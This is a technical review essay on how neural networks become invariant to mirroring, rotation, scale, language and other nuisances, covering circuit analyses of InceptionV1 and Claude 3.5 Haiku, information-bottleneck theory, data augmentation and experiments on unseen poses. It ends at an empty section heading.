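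μₖ(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ η(x · wₖᵢ),

where wₖᵢ is the i-th of n stored views, the dot product measures how well the new picture x matches that view, and η is a nonlinear function such as squaring.

Suppose the model has stored a left, a front and a right view of one person. A stranger's left profile might match these views by 0.8, 0.1 and 0. The pooled response is the mean of the squared matches, about 0.217. If the stranger turns to the front, the matches might become 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the response 0.22. A different stored view now contributes most of the response, but the response is nearly the same.

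This works for strangers because all faces change in similar ways as they turn, so views of a familiar car would not help. The invariance is approximate. Leibo and colleagues suggest that each stored view might cover about 30 degrees on either side. Because faces are roughly symmetric, a view at 30 degrees and its mirror image at −30 degrees would together cover the range from −60 to 60. The researchers tested whether the model could tell if two computer-rendered pictures of faces showed the same person. It did better than the same features without pooling, but did worse as the range of head directions widened.

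Farzmahdi and colleagues found that trained convolutional networks reach a partial version of this invariance. They showed AlexNet objects from nine directions and used a correlation to measure, at each layer, whether the differences between views stayed the same when left and right views were swapped. For faces, chairs, aeroplanes, tools and animals, the correlation was below 0.1 in the convolutional layers and above 0.6 from the first fully connected layer onwards. Units in these later layers responded alike to left and right profiles but still distinguished a profile from a front view.

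Pooling accounts for most of the jump in correlation. When Farzmahdi and colleagues replaced the first fully connected layer with a plain average over positions, the correlation was about as high. Training had made the last convolutional layer roughly equivariant to mirroring, so a mirrored picture produced mirrored activity maps, and averaging removed the difference. Neither an untrained AlexNet nor a vision transformer showed this jump.

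### The dog-head circuit

A network can also treat left and right alike by detecting each separately and then combining the two. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, traced an example in InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier that has to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog. They call the connected units and the weights between them a circuit.

InceptionV1 has two mirrored pathways over three layers, one for left-facing dog heads and one for right-facing dog heads. Units in each pathway have negative weights onto their counterparts in the other, so evidence for a left-facing head lowers the response of the right-facing units. Units in a later layer have positive weights from both pathways and respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

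A simplified version shows what the inhibition does. Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, and let c be the strength of the inhibition:

L = max(0, l − cr), R = max(0, r − cl), output = L + R.

A clear left-facing head (l = 1, r = 0) gives an output of 1, as does a clear right-facing one. If both kinds of evidence are equally strong (l = r = 1), the output is 2(1 − c). Without inhibition (c = 0), the output is 2, twice the response to a clear head facing one way. At c = 0.5 it is 1, and at c = 1 it is 0, which makes the circuit an exclusive or (XOR). Olah and colleagues describe the real circuit as having some XOR-like properties.

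Each connection in a convolutional network is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position of the two units, so the weights also encode how features are arranged in space. Some units in the pathways respond to a head with a neck, and their positive weights from the head units lie only on the side where the head should be. In the last step, the positive weights from left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in opposite directions, so the snout ends up in the same place whichever way the dog faces.

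The separate pathways and the placement of the weights are evidence that InceptionV1 does not become invariant simply by adding up eyes, fur and snouts wherever they appear. A unit that did this would also respond to heads facing both ways, but it would respond to a jumble of parts too.

Olah and colleagues offer other evidence that the final unit detects dog heads. The images they generated to activate it strongly contained features of dog heads, and the photographs that activated it most strongly were also consistent with a dog-head detector. They also suggest testing the unit with a three-dimensional model of a dog's head rendered from different angles.

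None of this establishes how much of the unit's invariance comes from the two pathways. Eyes, fur and snouts also influence the later head detectors through more direct connections that bypass the left and right units. The published weights also leave out a nonlinear step. Many layers of InceptionV1 compress their input before the main convolution, and Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together as if there were no nonlinearity between them. Changing the weights and checking the effect would be a better test. Olah and colleagues planned a later article with that test, but none of the nine articles that the journal Distill lists in the series is about the dog-head circuit. The circuit also covers only two directions, so it doesn't explain how the network handles a dog looking up or away from the camera.

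### Families of rotated and mirrored units

The two mirrored pathways are one example of a common pattern, in which a family of units detects transformed copies of the same feature. A companion article, *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), describes several such families in InceptionV1. Ten units detect curves, each at a different orientation. As a curve turns, one unit's response fades and the next one's grows. Other families detect the same pattern in different colours or at different sizes, though the units for different sizes are usually in different layers. Rotated copies are most common in the early layers, and mirrored pairs in the middle ones.

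Such a family is equivariant, because rotating the image permutes the units, although SEIS would miss this exchange.

Taking the maximum over the ten curve units would give a unit that responds to a curve at any orientation. InceptionV1 also has a more selective arrangement, in which the weights rotate along with the detectors. Its circle units, for example, have positive weights from each curve unit at the part of the rim where a curve of that orientation belongs. Write cᵢ(p) for the response of curve unit i at position p, and Wᵢ(p) for its weight onto the circle unit. The circle unit's input is

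s = Σᵢ Σ_p Wᵢ(p) cᵢ(p).

Rotating the image by one step moves each response from unit i at position p to unit i + 1 at the rotated position Rp. If the weights follow the same rule, so that Wᵢ₊₁(Rp) = Wᵢ(p), each response is multiplied by the same weight as before, and s doesn't change.

Suppose a simpler unit combines four straight edges instead of ten curves. Its weight is 1 for a top edge at the top, a right edge on the right, and so on, and 0 elsewhere. A complete square gives 4, and a square with one side missing gives 3, whichever side it is. Four edges in the wrong places give 0, whereas a unit that only counted edges would still give 4. The rotating weights therefore make the unit invariant to quarter turns, while its output still depends on how the edges are arranged.

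Olah and colleagues found the same pattern in units that respond to one colour surrounded by another. These units combine rotated detectors of colour boundaries. In the dog-head circuit, the weights flip instead of rotating. The same principle can also make a unit invariant to colour. A horizontal line detector gets positive weights from units that detect horizontal colour boundaries of every hue, so it responds to the line whatever the colours. *Curve Detectors*, another article in the series, similarly describes curve units as invariant to brightness, texture and colour.

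Designers of equivariant networks build this kind of symmetry into the weights. Olah and colleagues checked their account by training such a network, with half its units in sets of 16 rotated copies and the other half invariant to rotation. It learned counterparts of many families in InceptionV1, including the curve detectors and detectors of fur that parts in a particular direction. This supports the idea that the families are useful features rather than patterns that researchers imagined while looking through pictures, though the network was untuned and its accuracy was very poor.

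The families are only approximately equivariant. Some lack a member, and some units have connections that their rotated copies don't. The researchers also had to find the families by inspecting units one at a time, which misses features spread over several units. Many units respond to unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers attribute this to superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by representing each feature with a combination of units.

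Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, automated the search. The method learns a set of features from a layer's response to an original image and uses them together to predict the layer's responses to 32 versions of the image (16 rotations, each with and without a mirror flip). Comparing a feature's contributions to the 32 predictions reveals its symmetry. In InceptionV1, the contributions of a line feature repeated after half a turn and those of a curve feature only after a full turn, as expected. The features also grouped into families much like those found by hand.

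Some of these families also appear in networks without convolution. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that the second layer of a vision transformer contains curve features, each with its own preferred angle, and that together they cover all angles. One circuit in the transformer builds lines from colour contrasts and curves from lines, much as InceptionV1 does. This supports the idea that the equivariant families are general across architectures, but the study doesn't trace how the transformer turns them into an invariant response.

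### Adding two sizes in ResNet-18

Copies of a feature at different sizes tend to appear in different layers, so a network needs a way to combine them. Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, proposes that skip connections do this. Each block of ResNet-18 adds its input, channel by channel, to the output of its own layers. Units at the block's input usually respond to smaller patches of the image than units at its output. For example, if a channel's response to a small cylinder is 3 in the input and 0 in the layers' output, and its response to a large cylinder is 0 in the input and 3 in the layers' output, the sum is 3 for both sizes.

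To find such channels, Longon generated two images for each channel. One image, a, strongly activated the channel at the block's input, and the other, b, strongly activated it in the block's result before the addition. A channel passed if it met two conditions:

1. Doubling the size of image a, by cropping to the centre and enlarging, raised the channel's response in the block's result.
2. After the addition, the channel's responses to a and b were within a factor of 1.5 of each other.

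In the seven blocks that Longon searched, 77 channels met the conditions. Most were in two blocks, where about 18% of channels passed (23 of 128 and 46 of 256). The passing channels included some for cylinders, a spotted texture and a complicated curve. The conditions are fairly loose, since any increase satisfies the first one. To judge the 18%, it would help to know what share would pass if each input channel were paired with a random channel of the result.

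Longon then tested whether these channels help the network recognise enlarged objects. For each of the two blocks, he fixed the passing channels at their average activity and measured accuracy on ImageNet photographs, at normal size and after cropping away 10% to 50% of the width and height and enlarging the rest. He compared this with fixing ten random selections of the same number of other channels. If the passing channels matter especially for changes of size, accuracy with them fixed, relative to accuracy with the random selections fixed, should be lower on enlarged photographs than on normal ones. It was lower at every enlargement in both blocks, though the effect was small.

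The way the random channels were chosen could explain part of that effect. Some channels matter more than others at any size, so Longon kept only random selections whose damage at normal size roughly matched or exceeded that of the passing channels. But if selections are picked for unusually high damage in one condition, their damage will tend to be less unusual in other conditions. That alone would make the passing channels look relatively more harmful on enlarged photographs. Picking the random selections by their damage at one enlargement and comparing them at the others would help separate the two explanations.

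Longon calls the findings tentative. He identified the channels by their responses to generated images and didn't trace the weights behind them. If a channel detects one feature at two sizes, the weights that produce the two versions of the feature should also be scaled copies of each other, but nobody has yet checked this for these channels.

### One meaning in several languages

The language of a prompt can be a nuisance for a language model, because the opposite of "small" is the same idea in English, French and Chinese. But the model has to answer in the right language, so it can't discard the language. It needs something like toy layer B, with meaning and language represented separately.

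Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for this arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. To get around superposition, they trained a substitute for part of the network. It has 30 million features, each of which is rarely active and often corresponds to one recognisable concept. The researchers used the substitute to trace which features led to the model's answer when it completed a sentence, in each of the three languages, asking for the opposite of "small".

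The model used similar steps for all three prompts. Features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, and separate features that tracked the language helped to select the word. Of the 27 features that the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to remain in the simplified diagram for every language.

Lindsey and colleagues then changed each part separately in the original model:

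- **Operation.** They suppressed the features for opposites and added features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- **Starting word.** They replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, again from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- **Language.** They replaced the features that track the language, and the model gave the same answer in another language.

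These results are stronger evidence than shared activity alone, because features from an English prompt had the expected effect in French and Chinese. But the synonym features changed the answer only when amplified to about four times their usual strength. That is outside the model's normal operating range, so the experiment shows what the features can do more clearly than how much they normally contribute.

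To see how common shared features are, the researchers translated paragraphs on many topics and counted the features active for each version. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If two versions each activate 60 features and share 40, the score is 40/80, or 0.5. Compared with unrelated paragraphs, translations shared many features in the middle layers and few in the first and last ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. Because the researchers compared only two models, they can't establish that size was the reason.

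Some overlap could come from features that are active by chance, particularly in long texts. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) checked this by comparing the first and last sentences of English and French paragraphs. Translated sentences shared more features at the end of a paragraph than at the start, while unrelated sentences shared fewer. Chance activity should have affected both positions equally, so the model seems to build a more language-independent representation as it reads more context. Anthropic presents this result as preliminary.

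The shared features for largeness are not fully independent of language. They often have stronger direct effects on the English words than on words in other languages, and Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tested whether shared features depend on a dominant language by retraining models on different mixtures of languages. Shared circuits formed even when no language dominated, and changing a small set of features in the last layers changed the output language.

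Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. The method also treats attention, which moves information between words, as fixed. In the example above, the features for opposites seem to activate the features for largeness partly by changing where attention goes, so the traced circuit omits a central step of the calculation.

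### Tracing weights and testing transformations

Researchers have traced few invariances to the weights that produce them. The article on equivariance gives five examples of transformed units feeding into invariant ones in InceptionV1, which has about 10,000 units according to Distill. The article belongs to a series that Distill describes as early-stage exploratory research. For some other circuits in the series, the researchers chose units with especially clean weights, so the published cases may be tidier than most.

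For many purposes, a transformation test is more useful than examining the weights alone. Mirroring thousands of dog photographs would show how much the dog-head unit's response changes with every bypass and nonlinear step included, which can't be determined from the weights alone. But the test couldn't distinguish a unit that combines two separate cases from one that adds up parts in any arrangement, because both would respond similarly to a photograph and its mirror image.

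The weights distinguish the two explanations, and a picture that mixes parts of a left-facing head with parts of a right-facing one should too. It should activate the circuit weakly, because the pathways inhibit each other, but strongly activate a unit that only adds up parts. Removing the inhibitory weights should then raise the circuit's response to the picture.

The curve detectors have come closest to passing a test of this kind. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) works out the detection algorithm from InceptionV1's weights and uses it to build an artificial network that detects curves. According to Olah and colleagues, hand-set weights reproduce much of the original units' behaviour. But each curve unit responds to its own range of orientations, so the reconstruction confirms how the network builds an equivariant family without testing the later step that combines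 such a family into a unit that responds at any orientation.

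## Why training produces invariance and how far it reaches

Training sets the weights behind the dog-head circuit and the curve detectors, but an image classifier's training objective usually has no term for mirroring or rotation. It rewards correct labels, and toy layers A and B score equally well on it even though only A has discarded information about the speaker. If networks regularly end up like A, something besides the labels must favour it. Achille and Soatto propose that this is a limit on information. A layer that keeps what the label requires and can hold little else cannot also keep information about nuisances such as the speaker.

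### Sufficient and minimal layers

A representation z is sufficient for the label y if it holds as much information about the label as the input x does, so that I(z; y) = I(x; y). It is minimal if no other sufficient representation holds less information about the input. Achille and Soatto prove that a sufficient representation satisfies

I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y)

for every nuisance n that affects the layer only through the input. The proof takes four steps:

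1. The layer receives the label and the nuisance only through the input. By the data processing inequality, it can't hold more information about the two together than about the input: I(z; y, n) ≤ I(z; x).
2. The chain rule for mutual information splits the left side into I(z; n) + I(z; y | n), where the second term is what the layer adds about the label for someone who already knows the nuisance.
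3. The label and the nuisance are independent, so knowing the nuisance doesn't reduce the initial uncertainty about the label. The layer therefore has at least as much to add as before: I(z; y | n) ≥ I(z; y).
4. The layer is sufficient, so I(z; y) = I(x; y). Substituting this into the first two steps gives the bound.

Suppose the label is "yes" or "no" with equal probability and the recording determines which, so I(x; y) is 1 bit. A sufficient layer that keeps 4 bits about the recording can hold at most 4 − 1 = 3 bits about any nuisance. Three bits can identify one of eight equally common speakers, but if speakers and rooms are independent, the layer could then hold no information about the room. With sixteen equally common speakers, the layer could not distinguish all of them. A sufficient layer that keeps only 1 bit must be invariant to every nuisance.

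The bound is also tight. The input is a function of the label and one nuisance that combines everything else, and in this example the layer holds exactly 3 bits about that nuisance. A sufficient layer is therefore invariant to all nuisances only if it is minimal. A sufficient layer that isn't minimal can still be invariant to one nuisance, such as the speaker, while keeping a lot of information about the room.

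### Bottlenecks, noise and depth

The bound doesn't explain why training would make a layer minimal. One way is to charge the network for the information it keeps, by minimising

H(y | z) + β I(z; x),

where H(y | z) is the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the layer, and β sets the price of a bit. This objective is called the information bottleneck. In the toy example, layer A costs β, layer B costs 2β, and a layer with a constant output costs 1, because it leaves the word completely uncertain. Layer A is the cheapest for any β between 0 and 1. Above 1, the network does better by discarding the word too.

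Most networks train without this penalty, but their design can have a similar effect. If a layer z₂ is sufficient, then I(z₂; n) ≤ I(z₁; z₂) − I(x; y), where z₁ is the layer before it. Limiting the information that z₂ receives from z₁ therefore lowers this bound. Pooling limits the information by reducing the number of units. Dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero during training, limits it by adding noise.

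Depth helps because each layer can lose information about a nuisance but can't regain it. If the last layer is still sufficient, it is at least as insensitive to nuisances as every layer before it. Achille and Soatto warn that this doesn't make more layers better in general, since deeper networks are harder to train until the last layer is sufficient. Depth also doesn't force a network to lose information, because a layer can copy its input. For example, a probe identified 92% of speakers correctly from Whisper's last layer.

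Noise in the weights also limits what a layer can transmit. Achille and Soatto multiply each weight by a random factor with an average of 1. For one linear layer with uncorrelated inputs, they prove that the information per unit, plus a term for the dependence among units, is at least

g(α) = −½ ln(1 − e^(−α)) nats,

and exceeds this by at most a small amount when there are many inputs. The number α sets the noise. At α = 0.1, the random factor has a standard deviation of about 0.32 and g is 1.18 nats. At α = 1, the standard deviation is about 1.31 and g falls to 0.23 nats.

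Noisier weights also store less about the training examples, so this result connects invariance to memorisation. A network that memorises its training set needs precise weights, which let more nuisance information through. Achille and Soatto argue that ordinary training already favours imprecise weights because it tends to find flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. They cite evidence that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, has this tendency under certain conditions. Their argument therefore implies that ordinary networks are biased towards invariance, but it doesn't guarantee that they become invariant.

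They tested the theory by placing ten small squares at random on handwritten digits and training classifiers with different penalties on the information in the weights. As the penalty increased, the last convolutional layer held less information about where the squares were but the same amount about the digit. In a second test, they trained one network to recognise 40 facial attributes and another to rebuild each picture from the first network's activations. With larger penalties, the rebuilt faces kept the hair colour, sex and expression, but their backgrounds and hairstyles became increasingly random.

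The digit experiment estimated I(z; n) with a second classifier, trained to tell whether an activation pattern and an arrangement of squares belonged together. Achille and Soatto note that this estimate is not guaranteed to be accurate. If the classifier missed a relationship, the estimate could be too low. The researchers also imposed the penalty themselves, so the experiment confirms what the penalty does, but not that ordinary training applies enough of it.

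### When one speaker says most of the "yes" examples

The third step of the proof fails if the label and the supposed nuisance are related. Suppose two speakers record equal numbers of words, but one says "yes" 90% of the time and the other says "no" 90% of the time. A layer that keeps only the word is sufficient and minimal, with I(z; x) and I(x; y) both equal to 1 bit. The bound would then imply that the layer contains no information about the speaker. But the speaker can be guessed correctly from the word 90% of the time, so the layer contains 0.53 bits of information about the speaker.

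Repeating the proof without the independence assumption gives a looser bound:

I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y) + I(y; n).

The extra term is the information that the label and the speaker share, which is 0.53 bits here. A sufficient layer must hold at least that much information about the speaker, because anyone who can read the word from the layer can use the word to guess who said it.

Unclear recordings cause a bigger problem. If a recording sounds equally like "yes" and "no", guessing the word from the voice is still right 90% of the time. A sufficient layer has to keep the voice for such recordings because the voice helps predict the label. Achille and Soatto want invariance partly to stop the classifier from relying on accidental links between nuisances and labels in the training set. Their bound can't guarantee this when the link holds throughout the data, because the variable is then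 not a nuisance by their definition.

It wouldn't help to weaken the definition so that a variable counts as a nuisance if it adds no information about the label beyond what the whole input provides. If the input determines the label, every variable meets that condition, as Achille and Soatto point out, including the label itself.

### Infinite information in deterministic networks

The bound also relies on I(z; x) being a useful number. Once trained, a network normally produces the same activations whenever it receives the same input. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains what follows if its nonlinear functions are continuous and always increasing, like the S-shaped tanh and sigmoid functions. For inputs that vary continuously, I(z; x) is infinite. For a finite set of equally likely inputs, it is the logarithm of their number, whatever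 weights the network has learned. With 60,000 training images, for instance, every layer would hold about 15.9 bits before and after training. (ReLU networks behave somewhat differently, since they replace negative values with zero, but they have related problems.)

The information about a speaker remains finite, because identifying one of two equally common speakers takes only 1 bit. The bound still holds, but it is infinite, so it can't show how invariant the layer is.

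Researchers argued about this because earlier work had used compression to explain why deep learning succeeds. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) traces that idea to papers from 2015 and 2017 by Tishby, Zaslavsky and Shwartz-Ziv, which proposed that networks generalise well because they eliminate irrelevant information about the input. It credits Saxe and colleagues (2018) with the objection that the measurement of compression is ill-defined in a deterministic network. Researchers can get a finite value by adding noise to the activations or sorting them into bins, and the 2019 paper reports compression with estimators of this kind.

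The result then depends on the noise or the bins. If a unit stores the speaker as 0 or 0.1, bins of width 0.5 put both values together and give zero bits, while bins of width 0.05 separate them and give 1 bit. Finer bins bring the estimate closer to the true value, but *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) points out that binning suffers from the curse of dimensionality. With ten bins per unit, a layer of 100 units has 10¹⁰⁰ combinations of bins. Nearly every image then has its own combination, and the estimate returns to the logarithm of the number of images.

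*Information Bottleneck* (2021) calculates information exactly instead of estimating it, which is possible because it studies quantized networks, whose numbers have few digits. Even at low precision, networks with many units per layer lost no information about the input and so showed no compression. This is evidence against the idea that large networks must compress to generalise, at least if compression means losing information about which input the network received.

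Achille and Soatto avoid the infinity by treating the layer as noisy from the start. This makes their mathematics sound, but it means their conclusion is only about the information that survives the noise. Suppose a layer stores which of two speakers is talking as 0 or 0.001. With added noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1, the layer holds only about 0.00002 bits about the speaker. Without the noise, it holds the full bit, and a linear probe could read it. The theory therefore explains more convincingly why a nuisance might become too faint to matter than why it would disappear.

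### Augmentation and built-in symmetry

Data augmentation is a more direct way to teach an invariance, because the researcher chooses the transformation. Lin and colleagues found that it raised SEIS scores, but Moskalev and colleagues found that it was much less effective than building the symmetry into the network. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) compares the two approaches mathematically in networks without nonlinear functions, where the layers together are equivalent to multiplying the input by one matrix.

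The main result is easiest to see with an image of two pixels, a and b, and a transformation that swaps them. A linear network with one output computes w₁a + w₂b, which can be rewritten as

s + d, where s = ½(w₁ + w₂)(a + b) and d = ½(w₁ − w₂)(a − b).

Swapping the pixels leaves s unchanged and reverses the sign of d. If the training set contains both versions with the same target y, the average squared error is

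½[(s + d − y)² + (s − d − y)²] = (s − y)² + d².

Any dependence on pixel order can only add to the error, so the best network sets w₁ = w₂ and is exactly invariant. A network with this symmetry built in would have the same best solution.

The paper proves this for linear networks with a narrow layer and for cyclic groups of transformations, such as quarter turns, provided that the training set includes every transformed copy. Every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle, so moving in some direction still lowers the error. A third method leaves the data unchanged and adds a penalty when the network is not invariant. It reaches the same solution only as the penalty grows without limit.

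In the paper's experiment, a two-layer linear network was trained on 1,000 small images of handwritten digits, each in four orientations. The weights on pixels that map to each other under quarter turns converged to almost the same values. But the part of the network that was not invariant grew at first and later shrank towards zero, so stopping training early would have left a less invariant network. This augmentation needed four times as many training examples and about four times as many weights as building the symmetry into the network.

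Exact invariance is easy for these networks partly because it discards so much detail. An invariant linear network can use only the average of the four rotated pictures, much like the average over shifts that couldn't separate the strips 1100 and 1010. Nonlinear networks can keep more detail, but the proof doesn't cover them.

For two-layer nonlinear networks trained on augmented digits, the paper's scaled variance for an input x is the average over rotations g of

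(1 − f(gx) / f̄(x))²,

where f̄(x) is the mean output over all rotations. An output of 0.9 at half the rotations and 1.1 at the other half would score 0.01. The scores hardly rose on an unfamiliar dataset, which consisted of images of random noise. Moskalev and colleagues, who saw invariance deteriorate away from the training data, used deeper networks and a classification loss, either of which could account for the different result. In the 2025 paper, more training data made the networks more invariant, and so did a narrower middle layer. The second finding is what Achille and Soatto's bottleneck argument would suggest, though a network with fewer weights also has less freedom to fit each orientation separately.

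Theory also suggests that the average of many networks can be more invariant than any one of them. The 2025 paper proves that the average prediction of infinitely wide two-layer ReLU networks trained on fully augmented data is exactly invariant, even for inputs unlike the training data. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, cite similar proofs for ensembles, which combine separately trained networks. The errors of individual networks can cancel in an ensemble, so these proofs are compatible with the failures that Moskalev and colleagues measured in single networks.

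### Classes with few examples

Augmentation works only for transformations that someone can apply to every class. For other nuisances, such as a change of background, a network would have to learn the invariance from classes with many examples and extend it to the rest. Zhou and colleagues used handwritten Japanese characters to test whether networks do this. They made the class sizes very unequal, with 4,828 training images in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. They gave each image one random rotation, background brightness or stroke thickness and kept it fixed throughout training. They repeated the experiment 30 times, reassigning the class sizes each time so that no character was always rare.

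Invariance fell steadily as classes became smaller, for all three kinds of transformation. Smaller classes had fewer original characters and fewer transformations, so either could have been the cause. In a control experiment, every class had the same number of original characters, but larger classes had more transformed copies of them. The trend was the same, so the number of transformations a class appeared in mattered more than the number of original characters.

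Showing the rare classes more often later in training improved the network's invariance on them but didn't close the gap, because the network saw the same few images in the same few orientations. Zhou and colleagues got further by training a second network to generate the transformations and using it to make new versions of the training images. They didn't give this generator the class labels, which encouraged it to learn changes that apply to any character. For characters with varying stroke thickness, average accuracy over the classes rose from 39.5% to 49.2%, compared with 53.6% when augmenting with the real transformation.

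The generator made the network less invariant on the largest classes, where real examples were already plentiful and the generator's imperfect images did harm. It also didn't improve results on iNaturalist, a dataset of photographs of 8,142 species. But where the generator did help, the data contained enough information for the network to learn the invariance on rare classes, and ordinary training had failed to use it.

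### Classes the network has never seen

Biscione and Bowers (2021) report a much more encouraging result in *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*. They trained seven convolutional networks to name ten kinds of computer-rendered object, such as benches, buses and clocks. They trained each version of a network with one type of change: position, rotation in the picture, size, brightness, contrast or viewpoint. They then tested it on ten new kinds of object, including aeroplanes, guitars and sofas.

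The networks had no labels for the new objects, so Biscione and Bowers compared activations. In each trial they took the last layer's activations for a target object and five candidates, one of which was the same object under a different transformation. The network was correct if the matching candidate had the highest cosine similarity to the target. Guessing would give 20% accuracy, and the networks reached about 90% for every transformation except viewpoint, where they reached about 70%. Training on only 50 objects, five of each kind, worked as well as training on thousands.

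The invariances were specific to the transformations in the training data. Training on rotated objects didn't make the network more invariant to size, for example, and invariance transferred only between brightness and contrast. These results rule out the explanation that varied training images produce better features for all purposes.

To correct for the similarity between different objects, Biscione and Bowers also calculated

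(I − U) / (1 − U),

where I is the average similarity between two versions of one object and U is the average between different objects. If these are 0.9 and 0.5, the corrected score is 0.8. The networks trained on transformed objects kept high scores over most of the range of each transformation, while the others lost theirs after small changes.

The five-way test is still fairly easy. The researchers drew the candidates at random from ten kinds of object, so in roughly two-thirds of trials no wrong candidate would be the same kind of object as the target. In those trials, a network could succeed by telling a guitar from a sofa, without recognising the particular guitar. On photographs of real objects, accuracy for viewpoint fell to about 60%.

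Biscione and Bowers also trained a network directly to judge whether two pictures showed the same object. On new kinds of object, it was right 96.6% of the time for rotated pictures and 82.7% for changes of viewpoint, where guessing would give 50%. On photographs, these figures were 92.9% and 66.7%. The network's outputs, and not only its activations, were therefore largely invariant for unfamiliar objects. But Biscione and Bowers warn that retraining a classifier to name new objects from untransformed pictures may remove such an invariance, because learning a new task can overwrite what the network learned before.

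### Objects with missing poses

Perin and Deny tested a case in which the network learns an object's label but doesn't see the object in every pose. They rotated handwritten digits to eight evenly spaced angles and trained networks on all of them, except that one digit never appeared upright. A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did well on ordinary test images and much worse on the missing pose. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help, but using more angles did.

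To explain this, they analysed infinitely wide networks, which behave like kernel machines. A kernel machine predicts a label by comparing the new input with every training example, using a fixed measure of similarity. With eight angles, the nearest training versions of an upright 5 are 45 degrees away, and upright 3s and 6s may be more similar to it. With 64 angles, the nearest 5s would be less than 6 degrees away and would easily be the most similar.

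Perin and Deny derive a formula for the error, which depends on how well separated the classes are and how densely the rotated copies of each class are spaced. Training a conventional network on the other nine digits upright doesn't make it invariant to rotation. The network generalises to missing poses only when the gap is small enough to fill from neighbouring poses. They conclude that conventional networks lack a mechanism for learning symmetries that their designers haven't built in.

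That conclusion may be too broad. A kernel machine's similarity measure never changes, so the machine can't acquire features that tolerate rotation, whereas a real network's features change as it trains. The theory did match the behaviour of ordinary networks on rotated digits, which suggests that changing features made little difference there. But Biscione and Bowers's networks could match unfamiliar objects across rotations only after training on other objects that were rotated, so they must have learned something that also applied to new objects.

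*Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (Cooper, Harari and colleagues, 2021) reports a pattern between these results. The researchers trained networks to identify 50 individual objects, such as 50 different aeroplanes. Between 10 and 40 of the objects appeared in every three-dimensional orientation, and the rest appeared in only a narrow range. The total number of training images stayed the same. The researchers then mapped the networks' accuracy on the second group across all the orientations missing from its training images.

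The networks accurately recognised objects in views close to familiar ones, and in views that looked like a familiar view rotated within the image. For example, a network that had seen an aeroplane only from above could recognise it from above at any rotation. The networks also recognised some views whose silhouette matched a familiar one, such as the back of an aeroplane seen previously from the front. For the remaining orientations, accuracy was at or below the 2% expected from guessing.

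Cooper and colleagues predicted this map from geometry. Any change of orientation is a rotation by some angle φ around some axis e. Their formula includes 1 − φ/π, which is larger for smaller rotations, and |c · e|, which measures how closely the axis aligns with the camera's line of sight c. The second term is 1 for a rotation in the image plane and 0 for a rotation around an axis perpendicular to the line of sight. Together with similar terms for silhouettes, these gave predictions that correlated with the actual accuracy at above 0.8 in every condition they reported.

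Increasing the number of objects seen from all sides improved accuracy on the others, mostly for rotations in the image plane. The improvement also carried over between categories, for instance from aeroplanes to abstract block figures. Cooper and colleagues think that units learn to detect a feature, such as a wing, at many orientations, which helps the network recognise other objects with the same feature. The units' invariance for the fully seen objects closely matched their invariance for the others, which supports this explanation. But this evidence is a correlation, and the researchers didn't alter the units to see whether accuracy changed.

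Turning an object in depth hides some parts and reveals others, which they suggest may be why the invariance doesn't extend to such turns.

### Why the experiments disagree

These four experiments differ in what the network saw and in how the researchers tested it:

| Experiment | Coverage in training | What the test measured | Does the transformation predict the label in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
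| Zhou and colleagues | Very unequal classes, down to 5 images | Change in predicted probabilities | No, by design |
| Biscione and Bowers | Ten classes, all fully covered | Similarity of activations for new classes | No |
| Perin and Deny | Nine digits in all poses, one without the upright pose | Predicted label | Yes |
| Cooper and colleagues | 10 to 40 of 50 objects in all orientations | Predicted label | Yes |

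The last column may explain a good deal. In Perin and Deny's training set, an upright picture was never the left-out digit, so orientation carried information about the label. This information averages only about 0.016 bits per image if the digits are equally common, but all of it counts against the right answer in the test, because it rules out the left-out digit exactly when that digit is upright. By Achille and Soatto's definition, orientation was not a nuisance in this training set, nor was it for the objects that Cooper and colleagues showed in a narrow range of orientations. The training objective therefore rewards a network for using orientation when doing so lowers the loss.

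Biscione and Bowers avoided this problem by transforming all their classes in the same way and by testing on objects the network had never learned to label. Their result shows that tolerant features are available for a new object. The same network can still behave as in the other experiments, which show that a classifier often doesn't rely on such features when it learns an object from only a few poses.

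This explanation doesn't cover Zhou and colleagues' result, because they chose transformations independently of the class. Their largest class contained 61% of the images, and only about six of the 49 classes had more than 100 images each, so the network could learn the transformation thoroughly on just a few characters. It could also easily memorise the five examples of a rare class. Cooper and colleagues found that increasing the number of fully seen objects improves performance on the others, which suggests that spreading the same images over more classes would improve transfer.

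### Large pretrained networks

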